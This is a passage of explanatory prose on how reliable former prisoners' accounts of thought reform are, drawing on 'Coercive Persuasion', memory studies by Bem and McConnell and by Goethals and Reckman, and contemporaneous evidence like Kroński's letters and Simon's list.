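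*Coercive Persuasion* reports that its American subjects also changed their accounts. One had said on reaching Hong Kong that "we had no pressure put on us", but the former prisoners' later descriptions made the treatment sound brutal. The book followed up its subjects three to five years after the experience, and the 15 interviewed were chosen because they had been through the full process, so it cannot show how common such reversals were. The later accounts match other prisoners' reports of conditions, which makes them more reliable on that point. They are less reliable about what the speaker had believed in prison, because by then he was living among people who found the belief appalling.

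A person may also misremember his past opinions without wanting to deceive anyone. In 1970 Bem and Keith McConnell asked students for their opinions and a week later had them write essays against those opinions. The students whose views shifted could not correctly recall their earlier views and believed they had always held the new ones. In 1973 George Goethals and Richard Reckman found similar errors among high-school pupils who changed their minds about school busing after a group discussion. Asked to reproduce their original answers, the pupils gave answers close to their new ones, even though the researchers had said they would check.

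Both experiments were small, and findings of this kind have not always been replicated. If they are correct, though, a man who half believed in prison and recovered at home could sincerely remember that he had only been acting, and a man who had slowly converted could sincerely remember always having had doubts about his old life. An interviewer could not tell from either man's manner that he was mistaken.

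Statements made closer to the time are a better guide to what people believed, especially private ones such as Kroński's letters from Paris. A prisoner feigning belief could seldom risk writing down what he really thought. Simon did write himself a list, in French, of ten things he must never mention. He told Lifton that six months later he had confessed them all. The list shows what he had meant to hide, but not whether he confessed because he had changed his mind or because he was worn out.
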